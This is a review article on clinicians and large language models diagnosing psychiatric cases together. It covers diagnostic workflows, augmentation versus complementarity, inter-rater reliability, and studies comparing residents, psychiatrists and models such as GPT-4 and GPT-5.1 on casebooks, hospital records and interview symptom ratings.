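# Clinicians and language models diagnosing together in mental health: workflows and evidence

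## How clinicians and language models share a diagnosis, and how the result is judged

In a human-in-the-loop diagnostic system for mental health care, a clinician and a large language model work on the same case, and the clinician is responsible for the final decision. A large language model ("the model" from here on) is trained on text and produces text in reply to text. Depending on the system, it interviews the patient, rates symptoms, suggests a diagnosis or drafts the notes, and a psychiatrist, psychologist or other clinician reviews, corrects or approves the output. Together, the clinician and the model form a hybrid. How good a hybrid is judged to be depends on what it is compared with and on how certain the right answer is, and in psychiatry the right answer is often uncertain.

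### How clinicians reach a diagnosis

The clinician first interviews the patient about mood, sleep, fears, unusual experiences, earlier episodes and substance use, and watches how the patient answers. The clinician then judges which symptoms are present, sometimes informally and sometimes on a rating scale. The AMDP system, a scale used in German hospitals, lists 100 symptoms, and in its reduced form the clinician marks each as present, absent or not assessable. Patients often fill in questionnaires too, which have cut-off scores. *SimClinician* (Cenacchi, Cao and Richards, 2025) uses a score of 10 or more on the PHQ-8, an eight-question depression scale, to indicate moderate depression, and 44 or more on the PCL-C to indicate probable post-traumatic stress disorder. A high score is a reason to look further but does not settle the diagnosis.

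To make a diagnosis, the clinician matches the symptoms to criteria in a manual. The American Psychiatric Association publishes the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual* (DSM), whose latest edition, DSM-5-TR, dates from 2022. The World Health Organization publishes the *International Classification of Diseases* (ICD), now in its eleventh edition, although many countries still officially use the tenth. In the DSM, a major depressive episode requires at least five of nine symptoms during the same two weeks, including low mood or loss of interest. The symptoms must also cause distress or impairment and have no better explanation. Two people can both meet these criteria with only one symptom in common.

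Nearly all the evidence used in psychiatric diagnosis is language. No blood test or scan confirms depression or schizophrenia in routine practice, though the American Psychiatric Association's *APA Releases Roadmap for the Future of the DSM* (2026) describes proposals to include biomarkers in later editions. *Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment* (Lenz, Naamanka and colleagues, 2026) classed only nine of the 100 AMDP symptoms as dependent on observation, among them blunted affect and motor restlessness. Some symptoms are themselves features of speech, such as disorganized speech in psychosis and increased talkativeness in mania (Leung, Johnson and colleagues, *Generative Large Language Models in Mental Health Care Settings*, 2026). A system that handles only text can therefore use much of the evidence a psychiatrist uses, and far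 more than it could of the evidence a dermatologist uses.

### Disagreement and the reference diagnosis

Studies score a diagnosis as right or wrong by comparing it with a reference diagnosis that is treated as correct. The reference may be a textbook answer, an expert panel's consensus, or the diagnosis on a patient's discharge papers. All of these come from clinicians, who often disagree.

In *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century*, Boberg, Henriksen and colleagues (2026) measured how often doctors agree on a diagnosis. In 2025 they gave 1,038 doctors working in adult psychiatry in 19 countries two written cases each, drawn from a set of nine, and asked them to choose from a list of 30 ICD-10 diagnoses. Two doctors reading the same case agreed 54.9% of the time. If they had chosen at random from the diagnoses the doctors gave, they would have agreed 13.1% of the time.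 Agreement statistics such as Krippendorff's alpha and Cohen's kappa correct for chance by dividing the agreement above chance by the most that was possible above chance. Here that is (0.549 − 0.131) / (1 − 0.131), or 0.48, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Psychiatrists did not agree with one another significantly more than residents did, and years of experience made no significant difference either.

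Accuracy varied widely between cases. In the bipolar case, 94% of the doctors gave the reference diagnosis, but only 37% did in one of the schizophrenia cases, where 41% chose obsessive-compulsive disorder. Boberg and colleagues suggest that doctors focused on the obsessions and gave too little weight to the psychotic symptoms, which take precedence under ICD-10. Four of the nine cases were difficult schizophrenia-spectrum cases like this one, so the 55% average partly reflects the mix of cases and would not carry over to a clinic that sees mostly depression. However, the doctors all read the same preselected information and chose from a short list, which makes agreement easier than with a live patient.

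Clinicians disagree about diagnoses in live interviews as well as written cases. For the DSM-5 field trials, which used live interviews, Boberg and colleagues report kappas of 0.46 for schizophrenia, 0.28 for depression and 0.20 for generalized anxiety. Fixing the questions in advance helps with some diagnoses. *Test-retest reliability of the computer-assisted DIA-X-5 interview for mental disorders* gives a kappa of 0.81 for depressive disorders when the same people had a structured interview twice, but only 0.29 for social anxiety disorder. Clinicians also disagree about which symptoms a patient has. In the study by Lenz and colleagues, pairs of clinicians agreed on 65.4% of ratings.

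Across all nine cases, 66% of the doctors' answers matched the reference. The other 34% were not necessarily wrong, since Boberg and colleagues treat their reference diagnoses as informed points of comparison and not as the truth. An uncertain reference also distorts comparisons between clinicians and models. If the reference for a yes-or-no diagnosis is right in 90% of cases, and its errors are unrelated to anyone else's, a flawless diagnostician would score 90%. A clinician who is actually right 70% of the time would score 66%, and a model that is right 80% of the time would score 74%, so a true gap of ten points would shrink to eight. If the errors are related, the gap can instead look larger than it is, because a model that has learned the same textbook habits as the expert panel is marked correct whenever it makes the same mistake as the panel.

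### Five ways of dividing the work

Hybrids differ mainly in when the clinician meets the model's output and what is still open to change at that point.

In a first-opinion workflow, the clinician sees the model's view before forming his or her own. For example, a psychiatrist opens a referral letter and finds a ranked list of likely diagnoses above it. The psychiatrist can adopt, reorder or ignore the list, but once he or she has seen it, nobody can tell what the conclusion would have been without it.

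A second-opinion workflow reverses the order, with the clinician diagnosing first. For example, a psychologist might record "generalized anxiety disorder" after an interview and then read the model's case for post-traumatic stress disorder. The psychologist can keep or revise the diagnosis. Because the first and final diagnoses are both recorded, a researcher can count how many changes were improvements and how many were mistakes.

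Whether the clinician or the model goes first matters, though the best direct comparison comes from radiology and predates current language models. In *Who Goes First* (2022), clinicians read X-rays either with the AI's findings already on the screen or after committing to a provisional reading. Those who saw the AI's findings first ended up closer to them, including when the findings were wrong. Those who committed first rarely changed their reading when the AI's findings differed from theirs. Having the clinician go first therefore protects independent judgment, but it also means that clinicians don't use some of the model's good advice.

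In an intake workflow, software collects information from the patient before a clinician carries out the assessment. For example, a patient answers a chatbot's questions at home the evening before a first appointment, and the therapist reads a summary, perhaps with questionnaire scores, before they meet. The therapist can ask everything again and still has to make the whole diagnosis, but it is harder to notice a question the chatbot never asked. One worry is that clinicians will copy the software's output. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomized trial outside psychiatry, offers some reassurance because a classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had received the chatbot's output from the notes of doctors who had not.

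In the sign-off workflow, the model proposes a diagnosis or plan, which takes effect only after a clinician approves or edits it. A psychiatrist working through a queue might open a proposal reading "moderate depressive episode, refer for talking therapy", with the transcript of the model's interview attached. According to Cenacchi and colleagues, a clinician given a model's severity rating can accept it, raise it, lower it, or defer the decision. Clinicians can formally change everything in the proposal, but they may never have spoken to the patient, in which case they can check it only against evidence that the model collected.

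In draft-and-edit, the most modest of the five, the clinician conducts the session, the model turns the recording into a note or report, and the clinician corrects it before filing. For example, a therapist might delete a sentence about a panic attack that the patient never mentioned. The clinician has already heard the evidence firsthand, but still has to spend time checking the output (verification time). In *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026) warn that researchers can miss this work if they measure only how quickly a document is finished, and that checking can become passive.

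These categories overlap in real products. An intake chatbot that ends its summary with a suggested diagnosis is also giving a first opinion, even if its makers call it an intake tool.

### Augmentation, complementarity and the need for three arms

A hybrid achieves augmentation when it does better than the clinician alone. It achieves complementarity, which some authors call synergy, when it does better than either the clinician or the model alone.

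The difference matters because augmentation can occur even when the person contributes nothing. As *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out, a person advised by a more accurate AI can improve simply by following it every time. To show whether the model helped the clinician and whether the clinician added anything to the model, a study needs to test clinicians alone, the model alone and the two together on the same cases. Many studies only compare a model with clinicians, so they don't show how clinicians perform when they can see the model's answer.

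In the *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, unassisted clinicians had the right diagnosis among their top three in 37.2% of cases, assisted clinicians in 57.5%, and GPT-5 alone in 77.1%. Assisted clinicians therefore improved on unassisted ones by only about half as much as GPT-5 alone did, which a comparison of the two clinician groups would not have shown.

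Many studies don't report how the AI does alone. Strong and colleagues found 67 diagnostic studies that compared clinicians with and without AI, and 36 of them also reported the AI alone. Such results are even rarer across all fields of work. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) pooled 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers on generative AI, and only 171 included the AI alone. People with AI did better than people alone by about half a standard deviation (g = 0.53), but they did worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by about a third of a standard deviation (g = −0.35). The results varied enormously from study to study, so neither average predicts what a particular clinic would see. AI agents also did the searching and data extraction, with small human audits. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), by the same three researchers, had found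 the same pattern in an almost entirely different set of experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI.

Where the law or good practice requires a clinician to make the diagnosis, a service deciding whether to buy the software mainly needs to know about augmentation, meaning whether clinicians diagnose better with the model than without it. Complementarity is a harder test because the clinician and model together must also outperform the model alone. It shows whether the clinician's review makes the diagnosis more accurate or only makes someone responsible for it.

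### A worked example

Suppose a clinician and a model separately diagnose the same 100 patients. The clinician gets 70 right and the model 80, and their answers overlap like this:

| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Clinician wrong | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Now the clinician sees both answers and decides. If the 60 cases both got right stay right and the ten both got wrong stay wrong, the score depends on the 30 cases in which exactly one of them is right. If the clinician picks the right answer in a share *s* of these, the hybrid scores 60 + 30*s*. It beats the clinician alone (70) when *s* exceeds 1/3, but the model alone (80) only when *s* exceeds 2/3. A clinician who always picked correctly would reach 90, the best possible score.

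The two thresholds are the shares of the 30 disputed cases that a clinician would get right without weighing each case. A clinician who always ignores the model is right in 10 (1/3), and one who always defers to it is right in 20 (2/3). Tossing a coin over each disagreement gives an average score of 75, which a study without a model-only arm would report as a five-point benefit from AI.

Complementarity, where the clinician and model together outperform either alone, requires each to be right about some patients the other misdiagnoses. Suppose the clinician diagnoses 70 of 100 patients correctly and the model 80. If the model is also right about all 70 of the clinician's correct cases, combining their diagnoses can yield at most 80 correct, however well the clinician chooses between them. If they never fail on the same patient, the maximum is 100. A study has to report how much their errors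 overlap because their separate accuracy figures don't show this.

Different errors help, though, only if the clinician can tell who is right. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other*, prove a general version of this for yes-or-no judgments. If the clinician never departs from an answer both parties share, the hybrid beats both exactly when two conditions hold. The model must be wrong in more than half of the cases where the clinician overrules it, and the clinician's first answer must have been wrong in more than half of the cases where he or she switches to the model's. In the example, a clinician who keeps eight of the ten correct answers that only he or she had, and accepts 15 of the 20 that only the model had, scores 83. That clinician has overruled the model 13 times and been right in eight. If the clinician had accepted only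 12 of the 20, he or she would have been right in eight of 16 overrulings, and the hybrid would have tied with the model at 80.

The same paper gives counts from seven clinical studies, all of which used the second-opinion order. The studies covered scans, heart traces and endoscopy videos, and some simulated the AI, so they are more relevant to the arithmetic than to psychiatry. Three of the seven showed complementarity. In a knee-scan study that did not, the radiologists scored 76% alone, the AI 80% and the hybrid 77%. The published counts give an *s* of 49%, which is above the 44% needed to beat the radiologists but below the 56% needed to beat the AI. In a study of bowel lesions, *s* was 69%, above the required 58%, and the hybrid scored 80%, beating both the endoscopists (77%) and the AI (73%).

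Campagner and colleagues' counts show that in all four failures, clinicians kept a wrong answer despite correct advice far more often than they abandoned a right answer for wrong advice. In the knee study, radiologists did the first 238 times and the second 21 times. These counts suggest that the clinicians listened to the AI too little, much like those in *Who Goes First* who had committed to an answer before seeing the AI's advice. Campagner and colleagues instead attribute the failures to a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI gradually makes people less willing to correct it.

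The opposite failing is automation bias, accepting a machine's output without enough checking, so that its errors become the user's. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* divides it into errors of commission, where the clinician follows wrong advice despite evidence against it, and errors of omission, where the clinician fails to act because the system gave no prompt. Automation bias can occur even when overall accuracy improves. In the 100-case example, a clinician who accepts every model diagnosis goes from 70 correct diagnoses to 80, but now misdiagnoses all ten patients whom only the clinician had diagnosed correctly. To detect the bias, researchers have to separately examine the cases in which the advice was wrong.

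### Old models, current questions

Most of this research tested models older than those in use in late 2026. Leung and colleagues searched for mental-health studies up to March 2026 and included 66, of which 37 used vignettes (written case descriptions in place of patients) or simulations and only seven were prospective. They could pool results on diagnostic accuracy only for GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and GPT-3. A July 2026 paper by Lenz and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, but newer versions of both have since come out. Readers therefore need the model's name and, where known, the test date to interpret a result.

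A better model does not necessarily improve the hybrid by the same amount. Suppose the model in the example improves from 80 correct cases to 92, so that both are right in 67 cases, only the clinician in three, only the model in 25 and neither in five. Augmentation becomes easy, since the clinician now needs to pick the right side in just over a tenth of the 28 disagreements. To beat the model, the clinician must pick correctly in more than 25 of them, which requires finding the three patients the model gets wrong while hardly ever overruling it on the rest.

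## Psychiatrists reading written cases with a model's help

In two experiments, psychiatrists diagnosed written cases with and without GPT-4's answers. The first scored trainee psychiatrists alone, GPT-4 alone and the trainees with GPT-4, so it can show both augmentation and complementarity. The second did not score GPT-4 on the same scale as the doctors, but it compared doctors at three levels of seniority and measured the time they took. In both, the psychiatrists apparently answered before seeing GPT-4's answers, so these are second-opinion workflows.

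### Eleven residents and GPT-4

*Promises and pitfalls of large language models in psychiatric diagnosis* (Bang, Jung and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 psychiatry residents from one hospital in February 2024, using 21 cases from a DSM-5-TR teaching casebook and 95 multiple-choice questions from a DSM-5-TR exam book. GPT-4 and four open-source models answered the same questions five times each. The residents then revisited the questions on which they had differed from GPT-4, this time seeing its answers.

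A case can have more than one correct diagnosis, so the researchers scored the diagnoses with a measure called F1. It combines precision, the share of a reader's diagnoses that are correct, with recall, the share of the correct diagnoses that the reader found:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the casebook's answer is major depressive disorder and a reader writes down both major depressive disorder and adjustment disorder, precision is 1/2, recall is 1, and F1 is 0.67. A reader who names only major depressive disorder gets an F1 of 1, and one who names only adjustment disorder gets 0. Bang and colleagues used weighted F1, which averages the F1 scores for each diagnosis and gives more frequent diagnoses more weight.

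The residents scored 47.43% alone and 60.15% after seeing GPT-4's answers, while GPT-4 scored 63.41%. This is a large augmentation effect, closing about four-fifths of the gap between the residents and GPT-4. There was no complementarity, since the residents with GPT-4's answers still scored three points below GPT-4 alone. With only 11 residents, whose aided scores had a standard deviation of nearly eight points, a shortfall that small could be chance. Results on the knowledge questions were similar, with the residents scoring 62% alone and 82% with GPT-4's answers, and GPT-4 scoring 85%.

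### What the residents accepted

The residents' answers already matched GPT-4's on the questions they did not reopen, so a resident who copied GPT-4 on the rest would have finished with the same answers as GPT-4 and about the same score. Bang and colleagues measured how close the residents came to this with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of answers two readers share by the number of distinct answers they gave between them. A value of 1 means identical answers and 0 means no overlap. The residents' similarity to GPT-4 rose from 0.46 to 0.87 on the knowledge questions, which is close to copying, but only from 0.26 to 0.42 on the diagnostic cases.

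The residents were thus much more selective about GPT-4's diagnoses than about its answers to exam questions, and they mostly avoided its mistake of combining diagnoses that exclude each other. GPT-4 often listed major depressive disorder together with bipolar I disorder, for example, although the DSM does not allow both in a person who has had a manic episode. It also added adjustment disorder to major depressive disorder or post-traumatic stress disorder, although adjustment disorder is only for reactions to stress that do not meet the criteria for another disorder. Bang and colleagues call these comorbidity errors. GPT-4 made them in 30.48% of its answers, while the residents made them in 0.87% of theirs before seeing GPT-4's answers and 1.73% afterwards.

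Those percentages correspond to 32 of GPT-4's 105 answers (21 cases, five runs) and to an increase from two to four of the residents' 231 answers (21 cases, 11 residents). The published averages and standard deviations are consistent with one resident making three of the four later errors and another making the fourth. The group as a whole hardly picked up the habit, but one resident may have. The increase was not statistically significant (p = 0.44), though a study with so few errors could easily miss a real increase.

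This is good evidence that the residents did not paste in GPT-4's lists, but weaker evidence that they could tell its right diagnoses from its wrong ones. Anyone who knows the manual can easily spot contradictory pairs, and a resident who usually writes down one diagnosis per case would avoid them without weighing GPT-4's suggestions. A plausible wrong diagnosis that doesn't contradict another is much harder to reject. The letter gives group averages, not how often residents gave up a correct diagnosis for a wrong one, so it cannot rule out automation bias. Experiments with deliberately wrong advice test for that bias directly.

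The scoring also helps to explain how GPT-4 could contradict itself in nearly a third of its answers and still come first, because F1 rewards hedging. In the example above, a reader who is unsure between two diagnoses is sure to score 0.67 by listing both, and would have to pick the right one more than two-thirds of the time to do better on average by listing only one. A psychiatrist who has to choose a treatment can't usually list both, so a measure that counted only the main diagnosis might have narrowed GPT-4's lead over the residents or removed it.

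### Why the improvement may be too large

The residents reopened only the questions on which they had differed from GPT-4, so the answers they shared with it, whether right or wrong, could not change. The design therefore enforced what the worked example in the previous section assumed. In a clinic, a psychiatrist might reconsider a diagnosis that the model agreed with, or might become more confident in a shared error because the model seems to confirm it.

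Asking residents to reconsider an answer also hinted that it was wrong. GPT-4 was more accurate on average, so the questions returned to residents were disproportionately ones they had got wrong. A resident who had hesitated between two options could often gain a mark by switching to the other, whatever GPT-4's reasons were. No group of residents reconsidered their answers without seeing GPT-4's, so it is unclear how much of the 12.7-point gain came from the advice and how much from a second attempt at selected questions. A control group that reopened the same questions with GPT-4's answers hidden would have separated the two effects.

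The comparison between people and models has its own problems. Bang and colleagues point out that they told the models to act as experts, while the people were still in training, and suggest comparing models with board-certified psychiatrists instead. GPT-4 may also have seen parts of the casebook, published in 2023, or discussions of its cases during its training.

### Sixty psychiatrists at three levels of seniority

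The second experiment used real hospital records and fully trained doctors. For *PsychBench*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models on 300 inpatient records they had collected from three psychiatric hospitals in northern, central and southern China. They chose GPT-4 for the experiment with psychiatrists because it had the highest diagnostic accuracy. The paper does not date the tests, but its first version appeared in February 2025.

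The researchers recruited 20 junior psychiatrists with less than five years of experience, 20 intermediate ones with five to ten years, and 20 senior ones with more than ten. Each psychiatrist worked on ten records from a random subset of 100, so each record went to two psychiatrists at each level. For each patient, they gave a main diagnosis, an analysis of the alternatives (the differential diagnosis) and a medication plan. A specialist who did not know which study condition an answer came from rated it from 1 to 5 on seven dimensions, for a maximum score of 35, and a second specialist reviewed the ratings.

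| Experience | Score alone | Score with GPT-4 | p | Seconds per case alone | Seconds per case with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 years | 22.85 | 26.25 | 0.013 | 535.7 | 292.6 |
| 5 to 10 years | 26.35 | 27.9 | 0.276 | 337.0 | 217.4 |
| Over 10 years | 29.0 | 30.2 | 0.242 | 524.2 | 399.6 |

Only the junior psychiatrists improved significantly. With GPT-4's answers, they scored about the same as intermediate psychiatrists working alone (26.25 against 26.35) but well below unaided seniors (29.0). GPT-4 closed a little over half of the original gap between juniors and seniors. On these figures, a hospital that gave its juniors GPT-4 in place of a senior colleague would have lost quality.

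The p-values do not establish that the model helps juniors but not seniors. A significant result in one group and a nonsignificant result in another can come from similar effects, especially with 20 people in each, and Wang and colleagues report no test of whether the gains differed. Seniors also had less room to improve. They gained 20% of the points still available to them (1.2 of six), while intermediates gained 18% and juniors 28%. By that measure the three groups look more alike, although juniors still gained the most.

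### What the total score measures

Three of the seven dimensions concern diagnosis: whether the main diagnosis is correct, whether the alternatives are appropriate, and whether the list is complete. The other four concern medication, so a psychiatrist's total score depends more on prescribing than on diagnosing.

All three groups did well on the main diagnosis without help, often receiving the full five points, which left little room for GPT-4 to improve their scores. Wang and colleagues report fewer low scores with assistance, mainly among the junior and intermediate psychiatrists. The clearest diagnostic improvement was in completeness, with both of these groups listing significantly more of the conditions they should have considered. For example, a junior psychiatrist might forget to consider delusional disorder in a depressed patient with delusions, and a written analysis from GPT-4 could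 remind them. The juniors' accuracy in choosing alternative diagnoses did not improve significantly (p = 0.16).

Experience made a clearer difference in prescribing. Working alone, intermediate and senior psychiatrists chose medication significantly better than juniors did. One junior overlooked that a patient had already taken an adequate dose of the antidepressant venlafaxine for six months with little benefit. With GPT-4's answers, the juniors' medication accuracy rose by 14%, but adherence to treatment guidelines hardly changed at any level of experience. Boberg and colleagues found that years of experience made no significant difference to how well doctors agreed on a diagnosis, so experience may matter more for choosing a treatment than for making a diagnosis.

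The emphasis on completeness could also favor the assisted answers unfairly, because an answer edited with GPT-4's text at hand may be longer and mention more conditions whether or not the psychiatrist has understood the patient better. The specialist might even recognize from its style that a model had helped.

The hybrid in *PsychBench* may well have beaten GPT-4 alone, but Wang and colleagues did not have the specialists rate GPT-4's own answers on the same scale, so the study can't confirm it. They did score GPT-4 automatically on the full set of records, giving one point for the exact ICD-10 code and half a point for the right disorder with the wrong subtype. GPT-4 scored 56.06%, choosing from 77 codes. This score isn't comparable with the psychiatrists' 26 or 30 out of 35, but it does suggest that GPT-4 gave fallible advice to doctors who usually got the main diagnosis right. In Bang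 and colleagues' study, by contrast, the model outscored the people it assisted.

### Did GPT-4 save time?

Juniors saved 45% of their time, intermediates 35% and seniors 24%. The intermediates' saving was statistically significant but the seniors' was not (p = 0.705), even though the seniors saved slightly more seconds. The seniors' times probably varied widely from one doctor to the next.

These savings may partly reflect the experiment's design. Wang and colleagues report that psychiatrists in the assisted condition revised their answers by referring to GPT-4's before finalizing them. The paper describes one set of ten records per psychiatrist, and describes no random ordering of the two conditions or waiting period between them. The psychiatrists therefore seem to have worked through their ten records alone and then returned to the same ten with GPT-4's answers. A doctor who has already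 read a long hospital record will be quicker the second time, with or without a model, and may also notice something new.

If the assisted time covers only that second pass, the experiment did not measure a time saving. A junior psychiatrist who diagnosed a case alone and then revised the diagnosis with GPT-4 would have spent 535.7 + 292.6 = 828.3 seconds, about 55% more than working alone. To show a saving, a study would have to give each psychiatrist fresh cases in both conditions, in random order, and time everything from opening the record to the final answer, including verification. The *PsychBench* figures do not separate out verification time, and the psychiatrists in that experiment recorded their own times.

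### Overdiagnosis by models alone

Two later papers tested models without clinicians on the casebook that Bang and colleagues used, and both found that the models gave too many diagnoses. In the first, *Integrating expert knowledge into large language models improves performance for psychiatric reasoning*, Sarma, Hanss and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o directly for diagnoses. GPT-4o, the best of them, found 76.7% of the correct diagnoses, but only 40.4% of the diagnoses it gave were correct.

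The researchers then replaced the open question with decision trees adapted from a DSM-5-TR handbook of differential diagnosis. Dolan (2026) explains in *AI chatbots tend to overdiagnose mental health conditions* that the model now answered yes-or-no questions about the case, such as whether a symptom had lasted a certain time, instead of naming a disorder. Each answer determined the next branch. The researchers first had to reword questions that the models misread, including some that used the clinical term "ego-dystonic". With the trees, 65.3% of GPT-4o's diagnoses were correct, up from 40.4%, but it found only 70.9% of the correct diagnoses, down from 76.7%.

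Whether this tradeoff suits a hybrid depends on what the clinician is likely to notice. A clinician can see an extra diagnosis on the page and cross it out, but has to notice a missing one unprompted. The residents in the study by Bang and colleagues were good at leaving out combinations that made no sense. A model that lists too much may therefore suit an experienced psychiatrist who wants a reminder of the alternatives, while the stricter version may be safer for someone inclined to accept the whole list. Neither paper tested this with clinicians.

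Whether the model chooses the steps also seems to matter. In *PsychBench*, prompting models to analyze the patient against ICD-10 criteria before diagnosing lowered their average accuracy. With the decision trees, the steps were fixed and the model made only the individual judgments.

Newer models need less of this help. *Simulated Reasoning and Self-Verification for Psychiatric Diagnosis in Generalist Large Language Models* (Sarma, Hanss and colleagues, 2026), a second paper from the same group, tested four models on 106 vignettes from the casebook. The models included GPT-4.1 and o3-pro, and the versions tested dated from April and June 2025. Unlike GPT-4.1, o3-pro is a reasoning model, which generates intermediate text before it answers. The vignettes had 163 correct diagnoses in total. GPT-4.1 found 125 of these and added 108 wrong ones, while o3-pro found 135 and added 48 wrong ones.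 Those counts give F1 scores of 63% for GPT-4.1 and 78% for o3-pro.

To catch redundant and contradictory diagnoses, the researchers also showed the model its own diagnoses two at a time and asked whether the patient needed both or whether one explained the other better. This removed 36 wrong diagnoses and five right ones for GPT-4.1, but eight wrong and nine right ones for o3-pro. A safeguard designed around one model's mistakes can become useless or slightly harmful with the next model, and the same presumably applies to the habits of human reviewers.

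These scores are not directly comparable with the 63.41% for GPT-4 in 2024, because the two groups used different numbers of cases and different scoring rules. Still, the residents did not match GPT-4 even when they could see its answers, and a reasoning model would make fewer errors for them to find. Sarma and colleagues checked whether the four newer models could continue the casebook's text from memory and found no exact matches. That is reassuring, but a model might still have learned the published answer to a case without being able to recite the case.

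### From teaching cases to hospital records

Teaching cases are easier than practice because they are written to illustrate a diagnosis. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) report the largest test on real records in *Large Language Models for Psychiatric Diagnosis Based on Multicenter Real-World Clinical Records*. In January 2025, they gave GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and the Chinese model GLM-4-Plus the admission notes of 9,923 psychiatric inpatients from six Chinese centers, with the admission diagnosis removed, and compared the models' diagnoses with those made at discharge. GPT-4's diagnosis matched exactly in 71.7% of cases and partly in another 16.3%, for example when it identified an anxiety disorder but not the specific type.

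GPT-4's accuracy varied widely by diagnosis and age. It was right for 77% of patients with schizophrenia and related disorders and 75% of those with mood disorders, but for only 45% of those with behavioral and emotional disorders that begin in childhood. It was right for 79% of patients aged 60 or over and 61% of those under 18. Sun and colleagues suggest that this age difference arises because older patients have longer histories, steadier symptoms and more complete notes. GPT-4 also overdiagnosed rare conditions. It identified all eight patients who had a developmental disorder such as autism, but the reported precision of 0.308 means that it wrongly placed about 18 others in that category.

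It is unclear how much of the diagnosing the model did, because psychiatrists had already interviewed these patients, decided which symptoms to record and described them in professional language. The notes also named some drugs. Lithium points strongly to bipolar disorder and clozapine to schizophrenia, so a model could sometimes have inferred the diagnosis from the prescription. Sun and colleagues reviewed a subset of cases and concluded that such clues probably had a limited effect. However, the much weaker GPT-3.5 reached 68.8%, only three points behind GPT-4, which would make sense if the psychiatrists had already done much of the diagnosing when they wrote the notes.

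No clinicians diagnosed from the same notes, so the 71.7% can't be compared with a human score. The 66% from the study by Boberg and colleagues isn't a suitable substitute because so many of that study's cases were difficult. Scores also depend heavily on the task. GPT-4 scored lower, at 56%, in *PsychBench*, where it had to choose among 77 codes, many of them subtypes of the same disorder.

Material that no clinician has organized is harder for people as well. *Patterns vs. Patients* (2025) compared models with specialists in personality disorder on autobiographical interviews with seven patients, whose rambling transcripts often ran to more than 30 pages each. The specialists agreed poorly with one another and did worse than the models. The researchers think this may be because clinicians reading a transcript can't see or hear the patient. The models showed bias and overconfidence. Seven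 patients are too few for a firm ranking, but the result is a reason not to treat a specialist who has read a transcript as equivalent to one who has met the patient.

### Newer tools and trials

*Large Language Model–Powered Diagnostic Co-Pilot (“CapyEngine”) for Mental Disorders* (Wang and Jiang, 2026) describes a diagnostic tool designed for clinicians. CapyEngine uses GPT-3.5 to extract symptoms from a case description, searches a database of DSM-5-TR criteria for similar entries, has GPT-3.5 check which of them match, and then ranks the disorders linked to the matching criteria. Seven mental health professionals and trainees tried the tool in usability sessions. In the accuracy test, CapyEngine, ChatGPT-4o and three clinicians each worked separately on 35 licensing-exam questions, so no clinician used the tool.

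ChatGPT-4o listed the correct diagnosis in its top ten and top five most often. CapyEngine did worse than the clinicians on the top five. When only the first diagnosis counted, ChatGPT-4o's accuracy was 69 percentage points lower than for its top ten, so its first choice was right at most 31% of the time. The clinicians' accuracy dropped by only 26 points, and they had a borderline advantage over ChatGPT-4o on the first choice (p = 0.05). ChatGPT-4o was prompted for ten potential diagnoses but not told to put the most likely first, so its drop may be due more to the prompt than to the model.

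The result suggests that it is sensible for the model to supply a broad list and the clinician to choose from it. In *PsychBench*, too, the clearest diagnostic benefit was a more complete list of alternatives. But a long list also gives the clinician more wrong diagnoses to choose from. Wang and Jiang could have tested the combination by showing ChatGPT-4o's ten suggestions to the three clinicians and asking them to choose again.

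Newer experiments that pair a clinician with an AI tend to test decisions other than diagnosis or come from outside mental health. Ryan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the impact of AI on physician decision-making for mental health treatment*, showed 420 primary care physicians a patient with psychiatric symptoms and an AI recommendation, but the physicians were deciding on prescribing or referral, not the diagnosis. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* found that physicians had the correct diagnosis among their top three in 75% of consultations with AI assistance and 65% without it.

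## A model as an extra rater of psychiatric interviews

Lenz and colleagues tested models on identifying a patient's symptoms from a psychiatric interview, a step that a clinician has already done in written cases and hospital notes. Clinicians watched videos of the interviews, models read the transcripts, and both rated the same list of symptoms. The researchers then simulated using the best model to settle disagreements between clinicians.

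### Rating an interview with the AMDP system

The AMDP system is named after the Association for Methodology and Documentation in Psychiatry, whose manual defines its 100 symptoms. In the full version, clinicians also grade severity. Lenz and colleagues used the reduced form (present, absent or not assessable), since diagnostic criteria mostly require only that a symptom is present. Hearing voices, for example, is rated absent if the patient says he never does, and not assessable if nobody asked and nothing else in the interview shows whether he does.

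One trained actor played three patients, one each with depression, mania and schizophrenia, improvising after about an hour's briefing for each role. Psychiatrists trained in AMDP conducted the interviews, which lasted 24 to 33 minutes. Between April and November 2025, 108 clinicians from three German hospitals rated the videos. Most were residents, and the median experience in psychiatry was three years. Each video received between 39 and 53 sets of ratings.

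Three senior psychiatrists who teach the AMDP system set the reference ratings. They rated each video separately, then discussed it until they agreed on every item, which took about three hours per video. The clinicians had to finish their ratings within 15 minutes of the video's end.

Ten models received transcripts with no description of the patient's behavior. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview did best, each matching the panel on 72% of ratings when they had the AMDP definitions and the researchers took the majority answer from three runs. The clinicians averaged 68%, with individuals ranging from 36% to 89%. Lenz and colleagues used GPT-5.1 for the detailed comparison:

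| Interview | Average clinician | GPT-5.1 | p | GPT-5.1's percentile among clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 79% | 81% | 0.62 | 54th |
| Mania | 68% | 76% | 0.03 | 93rd |
| Schizophrenia | 58% | 60% | 0.68 | 62nd |

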